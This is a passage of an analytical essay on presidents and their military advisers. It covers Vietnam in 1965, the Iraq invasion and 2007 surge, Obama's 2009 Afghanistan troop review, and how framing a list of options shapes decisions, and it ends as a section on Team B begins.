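Some officers took from McMaster the lesson that the Chiefs should have resigned or gone public. Richard Kohn objected in 2002 that McMaster had called only for the Chiefs to speak frankly to their superiors and honestly to Congress. In *Masters of War* (1996), Robert Buzzanco argues that many officers had long doubted the war could be won, and that they asked for measures Johnson was bound to refuse so that they could blame him for the result. Greene's comments in November 1964 show that such doubts existed, but he also told Johnson to stay and win, so it seems unlikely that he was only preparing to blame the president.

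In *The Irony of Vietnam: The System Worked* (1979), Leslie Gelb, who directed the Pentagon's secret history of the war, and the political scientist Richard Betts reject the idea that bad information led presidents astray. They argue that pessimistic views reached the top, that presidents knew the odds were poor, and that each president did what he thought necessary to avoid losing. In their view, the policy failed because nearly everyone believed that South Vietnam must not fall. The telephone recordings, which researchers could not hear in 1979, largely support them, as does the meeting of 21 July. Ball argued there for leaving, and Johnson refused because he feared for America's credibility, the value of which no general could have settled for him.

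Gelb and Betts are less convincing on what the system was supposed to deliver. Johnson knew that success was doubtful, but that is different from knowing how many years and troops a failed war would probably take. Greene estimated five years and half a million men, and nobody examined his estimate. Johnson should have weighed it against Ball's estimate of the damage from leaving, though he might still have gone ahead.

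Cohen's explanation fits that gap best. He thinks the war suffered from a poor strategy combined with civilian control that was too weak, despite the legend of a president choosing bombing targets over lunch. Civilians restrained the bombing closely, but they rarely made Westmoreland explain how killing enemy soldiers would end the war. The July notes support Cohen here, but they also complicate his argument, because Johnson did put blunt questions to people who could answer back. If a president who has nearly made up his mind accepts weak answers, more dialogue may only make him feel he has been thorough.

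"Deference" therefore describes only part of the failure. Johnson overruled the Chiefs on how to bomb the North and whether to call up the reserves, and he kept them out of the conversations where he formed his views. He came closer to deference on the ground war, where he gave Westmoreland most of the troops he asked for without finding out how Westmoreland would win with them. Even there, Johnson did not trust the generals' forecasts, and he approved the troops because he thought leaving Vietnam would be worse.

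## What did deference and questioning each produce in Iraq?

George W. Bush's administration handled its officers in three ways during the Iraq war. In 2002 and 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, pressed them to invade with a much smaller force than they had planned. Bush then left the strategy to his commander in Baghdad for more than two years, while the country slid towards civil war. In January 2007 he overruled most of his senior officers and sent more troops. All three cases involve the same president and country, although by the last one Bush had more experience and a different secretary of defense.

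### Rumsfeld, Shinseki and the size of the force

The plan for invading Iraq that Rumsfeld inherited called for half a million troops and more than six months of preparation. He demanded a new one, and the Hoover Institution essay, though otherwise critical of him, says he had good reason to. It also reports that some civilians hoped to invade with a few tens of thousands of troops, until military planners showed them it would not work. Up to this point the argument resembled Eliot Cohen's unequal dialogue. A civilian challenged an old plan, officers defended part of it, and the final force was smaller than the plan required but larger than some civilians had first wanted.

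Rumsfeld's questions could also serve as orders. A scholar who worked on the Joint Staff in 2001 and 2002 recalls on Duck of Minerva that Rumsfeld sent him the same urgent memo three times because the first two answers were not the ones he wanted, and that the third answer was not what he wanted either. Churchill was also persistent about the invasion exercise in 1941, but he responded to Brooke's answers and challenged particular figures in them. When a leader will accept only one answer, he is in effect giving an order, but the officer who finally gives that answer appears to have agreed.

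The clearest clash was over the occupation. On 25 February 2003, less than a month before the invasion, a senator asked General Eric Shinseki, the head of the Army, how many troops it would take to control Iraq after the war. Shinseki, who had commanded the peacekeeping force in Bosnia, left the exact figure to the regional commander but suggested "several hundred thousand soldiers", because the country was large and had ethnic tensions. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, told a House committee that the estimate was "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to imagine that keeping order would take more troops than defeating Saddam Hussein's army, and said Iraq had no record of ethnic fighting like Bosnia's.

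Wolfowitz gave two reasons rather than simply relying on his rank, but neither was strong. A committee member with no military training could have raised an objection to each. An army can defeat another by concentrating against it, but soldiers who keep order have to be wherever people live. And the absence of ethnic fighting under a dictator is weak evidence of what will happen once he is gone.

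Shinseki retired on schedule that June. Contrary to a popular story, Rumsfeld did not fire him for his testimony, and the name of a successor had leaked from the Pentagon long before Shinseki testified. Still, the episode seems to have made officers wary of working for Rumsfeld. Government Executive's *Stakes high in battle between Rumsfeld, generals* (2006) reports, citing unnamed sources, that at least three serving generals declined Shinseki's job before a retired general came back to take it.

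Rumsfeld was rough when he challenged the invasion plan, but he was still probing, because he gave way to some good answers. He and Wolfowitz came closer to dictating on the occupation, when they dismissed the best-known military estimate without testing their own assumptions. Feaver argues in a footnote that Rumsfeld paid attention to the invasion, which succeeded, and neglected the planning for its aftermath, which failed. The Duck of Minerva scholar replies that micromanaging the invasion helped cause the later failure. He cites Rumsfeld's cuts to the military police, a good example because they were among the troops an occupying army would need most.

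### What the occupation showed

American troops took Baghdad in April 2003 and then stood by while crowds looted it. The Army's Third Infantry Division, which had led the attack on the city, wrote in its report that higher headquarters had given it no plan for what to do after combat. According to General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, planners had assumed that much of the regular Iraqi army would survive and help keep order. The army dispersed instead, and in May the American occupation authority formally dissolved it. The Hoover essay cites estimates that the resistance grew from 5,000 hardened fighters in the second half of 2003 to nearly 20,000 by the middle of 2004.

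Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation authority, later said that the most important change would have been more troops from the start. This supports Shinseki's general point, but his figure remains untested because nobody sent that many. More soldiers might also have achieved little without instructions about what to guard.

Officers shared the blame. Franks wrote the war plan, and the Joint Chiefs, apparently except Shinseki, approved it. Most of the planning for the aftermath took place under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's civilian head of policy, whose staff included the Office of Special Plans. *Reflections on Lessons Encountered*, a National Defense University study, finds no convincing evidence that senior officers vigorously debated the assumptions behind the war, such as the idea that a small force would be enough (Hooker and Collins, 2015). Some officers did have doubts. David Petraeus,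 who commanded a division in the invasion, told a historians' conference that he had feared the force would be too light whether the Iraqis fought or collapsed (Passport, 2018).

The Hoover essay concludes that officers should have leaked their objections and that some should have resigned. Feaver and Kohn would rule out the resignations. Shinseki used the lawful outlet by answering Congress honestly. His warning went on the public record, but by then troops were already in the Gulf and the plan was hard to change.

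### Casey's plan and Bush's deference

General George Casey took command in Iraq in mid-2004 and found no written guidance on what the administration wanted him to achieve. "I got a lot of questions," he recalled, "but I didn't get a lot of guidance or direction." The political scientist Andrew Payne interviewed Casey and dozens of other officers and officials. Payne's *Bargaining with the Military* (2023) describes how Casey wrote his own plan to train Iraqi forces, hand security over to them in stages and withdraw Americans as conditions allowed. Bush approved each version, extended Casey's tour and summed up the approach as "As the Iraqis stand up, we will stand down."

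Casey had a serious argument against sending more troops. He thought the violence came from the failure of Iraq's competing groups to reach a political settlement, so extra American forces could bring temporary relief at best. The plan therefore assumed that political progress would lead to security. Sceptics on the National Security Council staff believed the reverse, that Iraqis would not compromise until they were safe. Who was right was the central question of the war, and it was at least as much a political question as a military one.

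In February 2006 terrorists destroyed the al-Askari shrine in Samarra, one of Shia Islam's holiest sites, and killings between Shia and Sunni Arabs rose sharply. American and Iraqi commanders could see the violence, but according to the History News Network they recommended continuing the same strategy. In December the Iraq Study Group reported that attacks had risen from 70 a day in January to 180 a day in October. About 3,000 Iraqi civilians were dying each month, and 102 Americans were killed in October.

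Those figures showed that Iraq was getting worse, but not that another plan would have done better. Two operations in Baghdad that summer, Together Forward I and II, tested Casey's plan more directly. Iraqi units were supposed to fight beside Americans in large numbers and take over security, but many of their troops never arrived, and many of those who did were complicit in the sectarian violence. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, thought the first operation was achieving none of its objectives, yet nobody at the White House objected to a second attempt.

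Bush told Hadley in the spring of 2006 that the strategy was not working. In a 2015 interview, Bush said that by 12 June, when Casey briefed him on an updated version at Camp David, he had concluded that it could not work. But at a news conference in July 2006 he was still telling the public that he relied on his commander, and said he had told Casey, "You decide, General. I want your judgment, your advice."

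At first Bush simply deferred to Casey, but by the summer of 2006 he had rejected the reasoning behind the plan and still let it continue. Payne thinks he feared the political damage from an open split with his generals before the congressional elections in November. Hadley says that a president at odds with his military in the middle of a war is a constitutional crisis, and that he wanted the impulse for a new strategy to come from the commanders. Casey spent the second half of 2006 carrying out a plan that the president thought would fail.

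Casey did not know that the president no longer believed in the strategy. Telling him so would have helped, but the White House only dropped hints. Its staff sent him fifty hard questions, hoping that he would reconsider, and on 17 August Bush told a meeting that if Iraqi forces could not do the job, "we will". Casey went on defending his plan and offered no alternative, which he later regretted.

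### How the White House built a case for more troops

Bush needed more than his own doubts to challenge the advice of Casey, the Joint Chiefs and General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces across the Middle East. His staff and several outsiders gave him the other grounds he needed during the autumn of 2006.

The first step was to find out how many more troops were available. Hadley asked William Luti, a Navy veteran on his staff, what he would do if he were starting from scratch. Luti worked with Meghan O'Sullivan, the staff's senior official for Iraq. According to the Hudson Institute's *White House Warriors Review*, they found that the United States had enough troops to add up to five brigades, or 20,000 to 25,000 soldiers. The Joint Chiefs had thought the maximum was two brigades. In October Hadley passed the study to General Peter Pace, their chairman, hoping the military would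 recommend the option.

Bush also needed officers who believed in the idea. O'Sullivan had been talking for months with Petraeus, the future commander in Iraq, who was then in Kansas overseeing a new Army manual on fighting insurgencies. When she asked how many troops he would want if he were in command, he answered, "Everything you can get your hands on." General Raymond Odierno, who became Casey's deputy that winter, privately shared the doubts about the handover plan and consulted widely about an alternative. Bush could now use both men's views to challenge the commanders in charge.

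A detailed plan came from outside the government. Jack Keane, a retired general who had been the Army's second most senior officer, worked on it with Frederick Kagan, a military historian at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They proposed sending several more brigades, most to Baghdad, to live among the population and protect it. On 11 December Bush met outside experts, including Keane and Eliot Cohen. Those who favored more troops also urged him to hold his generals accountable.

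Accounts differ on how much Keane mattered. The journalist Thomas Ricks calls him the "spiritual godfather" of the surge, as the reinforcement became known, which would mean that outside experts found an answer the government had missed. Hadley says the White House already had the option and used Keane as an "external validator". In that case, Keane's main contribution was his rank, because a four-star general's support made it easier to overrule other generals. Both accounts could be partly true, since the staff had the numbers but lacked Keane's knowledge of how to use the brigades.

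The officers who were formally responsible were angry when they learned of these conversations. According to the head of the Navy, the Army's chief asked what Keane was doing in the White House "when we can't see the President". Casey told Keane that Keane was pushing a policy he was not accountable for. The complaint was fair, because Keane would not have had to answer for a failure. Petraeus replies that the war was heading in a very dangerous direction and that giving his views to Casey would have achieved nothing. *Political Generals in Irregular War* (Snyder, 2010), an Army officer's study of the decision, finds that commanders were deeply involved in making the policy but finds nothing sinister in their involvement.

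The secrecy also had a practical drawback. The proposal for five brigades surprised Casey, who had come to accept a smaller increase of about 9,000 troops and knew Baghdad better than anyone in Washington. An open argument between him and Keane would have let Bush test both plans more rigorously.

### The Chiefs' objections and what Bush offered them

On 13 December Bush went to the Pentagon to meet the Joint Chiefs in their conference room, known as the Tank. Payne reports that Rumsfeld, whose resignation Bush had announced after the Republicans lost the November elections, had refused for years to enter it.

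The Chiefs had two main objections. Another large deployment would overstrain soldiers and Marines who had already served repeated tours and leave too few troops for a crisis elsewhere. They also doubted that more American troops would solve Iraq's problems. Hooker and Collins add that some senior commanders sincerely believed a larger force would inflame opposition on both sides of the sectarian conflict.

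Bush answered the first objection by saying that the surest way to break the military was to lose in Iraq. He also offered to enlarge the Army and the Marine Corps. In January Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, set the increase at 92,000 troops over five years. The new units would form too late to relieve anyone in 2007, and the offer didn't address the Chiefs' doubts about the strategy, but it did address their longer-term responsibility for the health of their services.

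Payne calls the meeting a "kabuki dance", because Bush had already decided that troop numbers had to rise. Bush has admitted that he held it because he worried that dissent among the Chiefs would leak and weaken Republican support for funding the war. Lyndon Johnson had also nearly made his decision when he met with the Chiefs in July 1965. But Bush was better prepared, because his staff had spent months examining why the existing plan was failing and what the alternatives were.

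On 10 January 2007 Bush announced that he was sending five more brigades to Baghdad and 4,000 Marines to Anbar, a mainly Sunni province in the west. Petraeus took over from Casey in February. Casey had argued against this approach, but Bush made him head of the Army. Pace later said that Bush's handling of the review had left the president with "his entire military team recommending" a course he was comfortable with.

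The Chiefs were right to worry about strain. In April Gates lengthened the Army's tours in Iraq and Afghanistan from twelve months to fifteen. That December Admiral Michael Mullen, Pace's successor, told Congress, "In Afghanistan, we do what we can. In Iraq, we do what we must." Bush had judged that defeat in Iraq would be worse than the strain, and that decision was his to make.

### Does the surge vindicate either school?

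Feaver's article concludes that the surge vindicates neither the professional supremacists nor the civilian supremacists. If Bush had followed the professional supremacists, he would have accepted his commanders' advice and would not have ordered the surge. If he had strictly followed the civilian supremacists, Feaver argues, the generals might have revolted and destroyed the domestic political support the surge needed. He thinks Bush's mixture of pressure and persuasion worked better than either approach would have.

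Feaver served on the National Security Council staff during the review, so he is judging work he took part in. He had access that other scholars lacked, but also a reason to see the process favourably. Ricks criticised him for giving too much credit to Bush and his staff and too little to Petraeus and Odierno. But Feaver's doubts about Huntington long predate the surge. He says in the Miller Center's *Interview with Peter Feaver* (2019) that he left Bill Clinton's White House in the 1990s convinced that Huntington's model "works in theory but not in practice".

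His first conclusion is hard to dispute, but the second depends on a revolt that never happened. It was reasonable to fear a revolt, because retired generals had publicly demanded Rumsfeld's removal in the spring of 2006. Yet senior officers supported and carried out the surge once Bush had decided on it, and they might have done the same if he had ordered it in June.

Feaver's description of civilian supremacists also oversimplifies Cohen's view. By the winter of 2006 Bush was questioning his generals' strategy and looking for better commanders, much as *Supreme Command* recommends. Cohen would complain that he started late. Hooker and Collins call the surge decision a high point of Bush's administration and say the system worked as it should, but that is truer of the last few months before the decision than of the preceding summer.

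The argument continued in *Civilians, Soldiers, and the Iraq Surge Decision* (Betts, Desch and Feaver 2011), where Richard Betts and Michael Desch responded separately and Feaver answered them. The surge is awkward for Desch's 2007 position that officers should decide the size of the force. One could defend that position by saying that Bush did follow professional advice, from Petraeus, Odierno and Keane, but this concedes that a civilian had to choose among the professionals. *The Irony of Vietnam*, which Betts co-wrote, suggests that a well-run review is not evidence that the surge was wise.

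### Why violence fell in 2007

Violence did fall between May and December 2007. Monthly Iraqi civilian deaths dropped from more than 1,700 to about 500, and American military deaths from 126 to 23. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro examined the reasons in *Testing the Surge* (2012). Biddle was one of the outside experts at Bush's meeting on 11 December 2006, so he too had a connection to the decision.

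Biddle and his colleagues used declassified military records of violent incidents, by locality, and seventy structured interviews with people who had served in the coalition in Iraq. The interviews showed when Sunni fighters in each area had stopped attacking Americans and begun working with them, so the researchers could compare the trend in violence before and after the change in each place. This movement, known as the Awakening, started in Anbar in the autumn of 2006. Many of the fighters joined local guard units called the Sons of Iraq, which the Americans paid and which eventually had about 100,000 members.

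| Possible cause | What should be true if it is enough by itself | What Biddle and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Sectarian killing had run its course | Violence falls once mixed districts have become all Sunni or all Shia | Much of the violence was in areas that had never been mixed, and militias that had cleared one district attacked the next |
| The Awakening | Earlier attempts by Sunni groups to change sides also succeed | Earlier attempts failed when al-Qaeda struck back and the Americans could not protect the defectors |
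| The surge | Violence falls as fast before the Sons of Iraq form as it does afterwards | It fell faster afterwards in 24 of 38 areas |

They concluded that the surge and the Awakening were both necessary for violence to fall so quickly and so widely. More American troops could protect Sunnis who changed sides, and those Sunnis could tell the Americans who the insurgents were.

The local comparison suggests that the Sons of Iraq made a difference, but 24 areas out of 38 is not overwhelming evidence, since about half might have improved faster afterwards by chance. Critics in the same journal argued that the study exaggerated the role of the Sons of Iraq. They gave more weight to Muqtada al-Sadr, the Shia leader who declared a unilateral ceasefire for his militia in August 2007. His decision is hard to separate from the surge, since he may have been reacting to American pressure as well as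 to rivals and public opinion among the Shia.

Bush could not have counted on all this when he made his decision. He knew about the Awakening in Anbar, and in his January speech he cited the tribal leaders' new willingness to fight al-Qaeda as a reason for sending the Marines there. But he had no assurance of 100,000 Sunni guards or a Shia ceasefire. With less cooperation from Iraqis, the same review and the same five brigades might have produced a costly failure. The review still deserves credit for identifying the assumption on which Casey's plan depended, comparing it with the evidence from Baghdad and finding a workable alternative. The fall in violence does not excuse the review's worst faults, which were the months of delay and the exclusion of Casey.

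### What the surge did not achieve

The surge was meant to give Iraqi politicians enough security to reach a settlement. In September 2007 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that Iraq had met only 3 of 18 benchmarks set in US law and partly met 4 more. Iraqi politicians made some progress in 2008 but reached no lasting agreement on sharing power. After American troops left in 2011, Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's government became intensely sectarian, and the Iraqi army weakened. In 2014 the Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities.

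Hooker and Collins credit the surge with helping to reduce violence by 95 per cent and preventing an American defeat. They report that some people think it created the conditions for a settlement and the withdrawal wasted them, while others think it was only a tactical success that Maliki's failures undid. Bush had signed the agreement that set the deadline for withdrawal. Neither view can be tested, because no one can know what would have happened if American troops had stayed.

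Casey's judgement looks better over this longer period than it did in 2007. He was wrong to rely on Iraqi forces that were not ready, and he underestimated how much additional American troops could reduce the killing. But he had also said that any relief would be temporary unless Iraq's factions reconciled, which they did not.

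## How can the choice of options decide the answer?

In 2006 George Casey discussed several ways of improving security in Iraq with the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In a 2012 book that Hooker and Collins quote, he wrote, "I only presented the President the course of action we selected." President Bush could reject Casey's plan, but he could not pick one of the alternatives Casey had considered and dropped.

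Specialists usually write the list of options put before a decision-maker, which gives them influence over decisions they have no authority to make. They can leave an option out, as Casey did, or place the one they prefer between two that no one would choose. They can also estimate costs and risks so that only one option looks sensible. Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes (2016), in *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, recall that an estimate of 400,000 troops for an intervention in Bosnia "paralyzed" Bill Clinton's administration. They attribute such high figures to professional caution rather than manipulation, but the figures narrow the choice either way.

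### Experiments on menus

Placing the favoured option between two unattractive ones is an old way to steer a decision. The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) quotes Gelb and Betts on Vietnam policy papers "loaded with false options", which offered humiliating defeat, total war and something in between.

Experiments show that adding an option can change which of the existing ones people choose. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When other people were also offered a third camera at about $470, 57 per cent chose the middle one, 22 per cent the cheapest and 21 per cent the most expensive. The $240 camera gained seven percentage points, although a new product should only take buyers from the existing ones. This shift towards the middle option is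 called the compromise effect. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had found a related decoy effect in 1982, in which people are more likely to choose an option when the menu also contains a similar one that is plainly worse.

Two papers give reason to expect these effects in expert advice too. Simonson reported in 1989 that both effects tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choice to others, as presidents must. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that the decoy effect appeared mainly when numbers described the options, and largely disappeared when people could see or try the options themselves. War options also usually reach a president as numbers, of troops and dollars.

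But choosing a camera takes a minute, while a president can take weeks and knows that the people who wrote the options have a preference. In early 2009 Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer who led a review of the Afghan war for Barack Obama, put his own recommendation between two extremes. "Everyone recognized this for the stunt it was," Bob Woodward wrote in a passage that The National Interest quotes. The middle option may also be the best one, if honest specialists have put the least promising options at the extremes. The experiments justify suspicion, but they don't show how often framing changes a president's mind. Leaving an option out is probably more powerful, because even a president who recognizes the framing can't choose a war plan that nobody has written.

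### Obama and the 40,000

Obama's distrust of the Pentagon's numbers began soon after he took office. Davidson and colleagues describe a request for 30,000 more troops for Afghanistan, a review that found an immediate need for only 13,000, and another count of 17,000. Obama eventually sent 21,000. In his memoir, *A Promised Land* (2020), he recalls Vice President Joe Biden warning him around this time not to let the generals "jam" him.

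In the summer of 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander in Afghanistan, assessed the war and warned that it could fail without more resources. Bob Woodward published the leaked assessment in the *Washington Post* on 21 September, while Obama was still reviewing the strategy. On 1 October McChrystal publicly defended his approach in London. The leak made it politically riskier for Obama to refuse more troops, because if the war then went badly, the public would know that his commander had warned him. Leon Panetta, the director of the CIA, told colleagues that "No Democratic president can go against military advice, especially if he asked for it", according to Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010).

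McChrystal wanted 40,000 more troops for a counterinsurgency campaign, in which soldiers protect the population while local forces grow. The National Interest gives his lower option as 10,000 to 11,000, mostly trainers, while Davidson and colleagues give 20,000. The two accounts probably describe different stages of the review, since the 20,000 option came from elsewhere.

| Extra US troops | Main supporters | Purpose |
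|---|---|---|
| 10,000–11,000 | None prominent | Mostly to train Afghan forces |
| 20,000 | Biden and General James Cartwright | Half to hunt the Taliban, half to train Afghan forces |
| 30,000–35,000 | Robert Gates, the secretary of defense | To disrupt and degrade the Taliban |
| 40,000 | McChrystal, Admiral Michael Mullen and General David Petraeus | Counterinsurgency |
| 85,000 | None prominent | A larger counterinsurgency |

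The 20,000 option began with Biden, who wanted to add troops for raids on the Taliban instead of expanding the effort to protect the population. When the White House asked for an analysis, McChrystal replied in a two-page paper that raids would fail without the intelligence that troops gather by living among villagers. Biden answered that the 68,000 Americans already in the country could gather it. He asked Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for a proper military plan.

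Cartwright proposed 10,000 special forces troops and 10,000 trainers. Antony Blinken, an adviser to Vice President Biden, wrote this up in a memo, which Biden gave to Obama. In Woodward's account, Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told Cartwright, "We're not providing that." Cartwright replied that he was not "in the business of withholding options". By law, Cartwright, like any member of the Joint Chiefs, could give independent advice, and the chairman had to present it alongside his own. Obama then ordered Gates and Mullen to bring him the option.

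Mullen tested the rival proposals on 14 October in a four-hour war game. Lieutenant General Douglas Lute of the National Security Council staff urged his colleagues to boycott it because he expected it to endorse sending 40,000 troops. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, had suggested the game after reading about the Sigma games on Vietnam, in which officials had played both sides. But Mullen's version was a seminar, with no opposing team to respond to each move. Petraeus, who commanded American forces across the region, said he knew no way to simulate a counterinsurgency. He and Mullen still concluded that 20,000 troops would not work, while Cartwright thought the game had not ruled out his option. Blair asked when the next game would be, but no other game was held.

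On 26 October Obama complained that he had "40,000 and nothing". By 11 November he had four options but was still dissatisfied. "You have given me one option," he told his military advisers, according to *Military thwarted president seeking choice in Afghanistan* (Woodward 2010). Mullen protested that they had tried to present a range. But everyone had acknowledged that two of the options were not feasible, and Obama regarded the other two as variations on the 40,000.

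One of those variations came from Gates, who had proposed three American combat brigades with supporting units, or 30,000 to 35,000 troops, in a memo of 30 October. He reasoned that at least 5,000 of the 40,000 could not arrive for about a year, and that allies could supply 5,000 or more. On 1 December, Obama announced at West Point that he would send 30,000 troops and begin withdrawing them after 18 months.

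### Where the accounts conflict

Woodward writes that Obama "ended up designing his own strategy", while Hooker and Collins say that Gates recommended the 30,000 troops. Woodward's book supports their account of the number, because it describes Gates's October memo. Gates had also suggested evaluating the campaign after 12 to 18 months. Obama's influence is clearer in the demands behind the plan. He had insisted on a faster deployment, a way out and a less ambitious aim than defeating the Taliban.

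They also disagree about motive. Woodward reports that Obama later told aides the military had been "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted". In his memoir, *Duty* (2014), Gates describes Obama as "infuriated" by the leak. But Hooker and Collins say that neither Gates nor Mullen saw a calculated plan in the generals' public remarks. Gates also quotes Obama wondering whether officers resented that he had never served, or thought him too young to notice what they were doing.

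Woodward's account calls for some caution because he had published the leak himself and relied on participants who wanted to justify their own conduct. But if he is right about Mullen and Cartwright, Mullen tried to keep an option from the president. Mullen may have done so because he thought it would fail, which would make him less of a schemer. Obama still had a right to hear the option and Mullen's reasons for rejecting it.

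Near the end of the review, the Pentagon asked to exceed the agreed troop total by 4,500 "enablers", the support troops that combat units depend on. Obama snapped, "I'm done with this!", and his deputy national security adviser doubted the troops were needed. Gates wrote that he came closer to resigning that day than at any other time in the job. The White House saw the request as another attempt to enlarge the force, while Gates thought people without military experience were second-guessing a basic requirement. Both reactions are understandable after ten months of arguments.

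### The officers' reply

Officers answer that they can't design good options until someone tells them what the options are for. Janine Davidson, a former Air Force pilot who worked on war plans as a civilian in the Pentagon, examined this mutual frustration in *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making* (2013). The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) summarises the problem she identified: civilians ask for options before they give the clear guidance that officers expect to have first.

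In a later paper, Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes explain how this can produce a lopsided set of options without anyone intending it. Under military doctrine, a regional commander should prepare several ways of reaching a stated goal. Each full plan requires detailed calculations of troops, transport and supplies, so planners short of time often work out one preferred course and add sketchier "high" and "low" variants. The result resembles the "Option C" trick. A president can test it by asking what goal would make the low variant the right choice. If no one can say, the variant is probably there only to fill out the list.

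The Afghan review strongly supports this defence. The Nation's *Exit* recounts how McChrystal showed the White House a slide that gave his mission as "Defeat the Taliban. Secure the Population", and someone asked whether he really thought that was his mission. On 30 October Casey, by then the head of the Army, told Obama that he too still understood the aim to be defeating the Taliban. When Obama said it was only to disrupt them, Casey replied that this made "a big difference" to the number of troops required. Obama had been demanding smaller options for weeks while some of his most senior officers were planning for a larger goal. He had also narrowed the options himself at the end of September, when he ruled out withdrawal.

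Civilians sometimes ask for options because they do not want to commit to an objective. After Syria began to break down in 2011, the White House kept requesting military options for two years without deciding whether to intervene, and conditions changed so quickly that many of the plans became useless. In the previous decade, officers refused to discuss options for stopping the killing in Darfur, in Sudan, until they had a formal order to plan. Civilians never gave the order because they feared it would leak.

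Davidson and colleagues conclude that presidents and the military have to work out goals and options together, rather than presidents settling their aims first, because a president can't sensibly choose a goal without knowing roughly what it would require. They praise a public letter on Syria that General Martin Dempsey, Mullen's successor, wrote to a senator in 2013. It set out five options in plain language, each with its own goal, costs and risks, and made clear that none offered a quick solution. But the letter was short only because planners had already worked on Syria for two years.

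### "Best military advice"

Minutes before the meeting of 11 November, Petraeus told CNN that his job was to give the president "our best professional military advice". Senior officers often describe their role this way. James Golby, an Army officer and political scientist, and Mara Karlin object to the phrase "best military advice" in *Why "Best Military Advice" is Bad for the Military* (2018). According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, they argue that it is poorly defined and has no basis in statute, military doctrine or professional norms. They also worry that younger officers will come to treat it as an ideal.

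Feaver and Kohn explain that civilians dislike the phrase "best military advice" because "best" implies that only one answer is acceptable. If a president rejects the advice and it leaks, critics already have an argument against the decision. Professionals are also supposed to give their best judgement all the time, so the label adds little except pressure to accept the advice.

Feaver and Kohn acknowledge a more generous reading, in which officers are promising sound professional judgement whether or not the boss will like it. Hooker and Collins defend the idea on similar grounds, provided that officers take account of politics, economics and diplomacy and express any dissent privately. They quote General Lloyd Austin, later secretary of defense, who called giving such advice "a sacred responsibility".

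Dempsey used the phrase in his Syria letter while offering five options, so it doesn't have to mean a single recommendation. It does harm when an officer uses it to present one course as the only professional view. Used that way in 2009, it would have hidden the disagreement between Mullen and Cartwright, the country's two most senior officers.

### What Obama tried, and what it cost

Obama got a new option by describing the limits it had to meet. The day after he complained that his options were "40,000 and nothing", his national security adviser, James Jones, sent Gates a written request for a plan that would bring troops in faster and fit the conditions Obama had discussed. Gates replied within three days, which suggests the Pentagon could produce alternatives quickly once it knew what the president would accept.

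A plan that fits a president's limits may still not achieve its purpose. Warden (2013), in *Was Obama's 2009 Afghanistan Surge Based on Sound Strategy?*, credits Obama with considering several options but finds the logic of the chosen plan questionable. Announcing a withdrawal date also let the Taliban know how long they had to wait for the extra troops to start leaving. If planners expect a president to approve less than they request, they have a reason to ask for more, and doing so would confirm civilians' existing suspicion that the military inflates its requests. A former White House official told the writer Rosa Brooks that officers who need 50,000 troops will request 100,000 if they expect the White House to halve the number.

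Obama also sought out officers who disagreed with the recommendation. Besides Cartwright, he heard from General James Conway, the head of the Marines, who advised him at the 30 October meeting not to "subscribe to long-term nation building". Jones and his deputy encouraged Karl Eikenberry, the ambassador in Kabul and a retired general, to put his doubts in a cable. Eikenberry warned that more troops would make Afghans more dependent on the United States and that the White House had not studied every alternative.

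These conversations gave Obama arguments he would not have heard from Mullen, but also damaged relationships he needed. Mullen and Cartwright were barely speaking, according to some Pentagon civilians. Mullen called Eikenberry's cable "a betrayal of our system". McChrystal had no warning of it, although he and Eikenberry had to run the war together. Obama could have reduced this damage by asking for dissenting views openly at the start, so that no officer had to go around a superior to offer them.

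At the end of the review, Obama dictated his own orders, which aides called a "terms sheet". Woodward says it was six pages long, while Davidson and colleagues say five. It left the Pentagon less room to reinterpret the decision, but it took a day of the president's time and brought him close to writing the military plan himself. Small Wars Journal's *Woodward describes Obama's incoherent "terms sheet"* (2010) criticised it for resembling a legal contract between Obama and his generals.

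Obama had more success when he questioned a single number. McChrystal wanted to expand the Afghan army and police to 400,000, which would cost $55 billion to build and $8 billion a year to maintain. Obama asked where the figure came from. McChrystal's staff had applied a standard ratio of one soldier or policeman for every 40 to 50 people to the whole country, although the insurgency was mostly confined to the areas of the Pashtuns, an ethnic group that made up about 42 per cent of the population. Obama also asked how likely it was that the military could recruit and train so many people well. McChrystal took more than two meetings to answer that the risk was moderate for the army and high for the police. Obama refused to approve the target and told the military to set goals year by year.

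## Does a second team of analysts help?

A leader who doubts the experts but can't check their work can seek alternative analysis, a second assessment by people outside the body that normally makes it. Jack Keane and Frederick Kagan, for example, gave George W. Bush a plan for Iraq in 2006. A second team may notice an assumption that the regular experts share and have stopped questioning. But whoever picks the team may choose people for the conclusion they are expected to reach, giving the leader a favoured answer with experts' names on it. Critics have made that accusation about two American exercises, one on the Soviet Union in 1976 and one on Iraq in 2002. Paul Wolfowitz advised the first and was Rumsfeld's deputy during the second.

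### How Team B came about

During the Cold War, the American intelligence agencies regularly agreed on a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Their record was uneven. In 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. In 1964 they expected 400 to 700 by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. These figures come from Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in a history published by the CIA. Garthoff, who had worked on such estimates, traces the second error to an assumption that Soviet leaders would settle for enough missiles to deter an attack, even though the United States had already built more than that.

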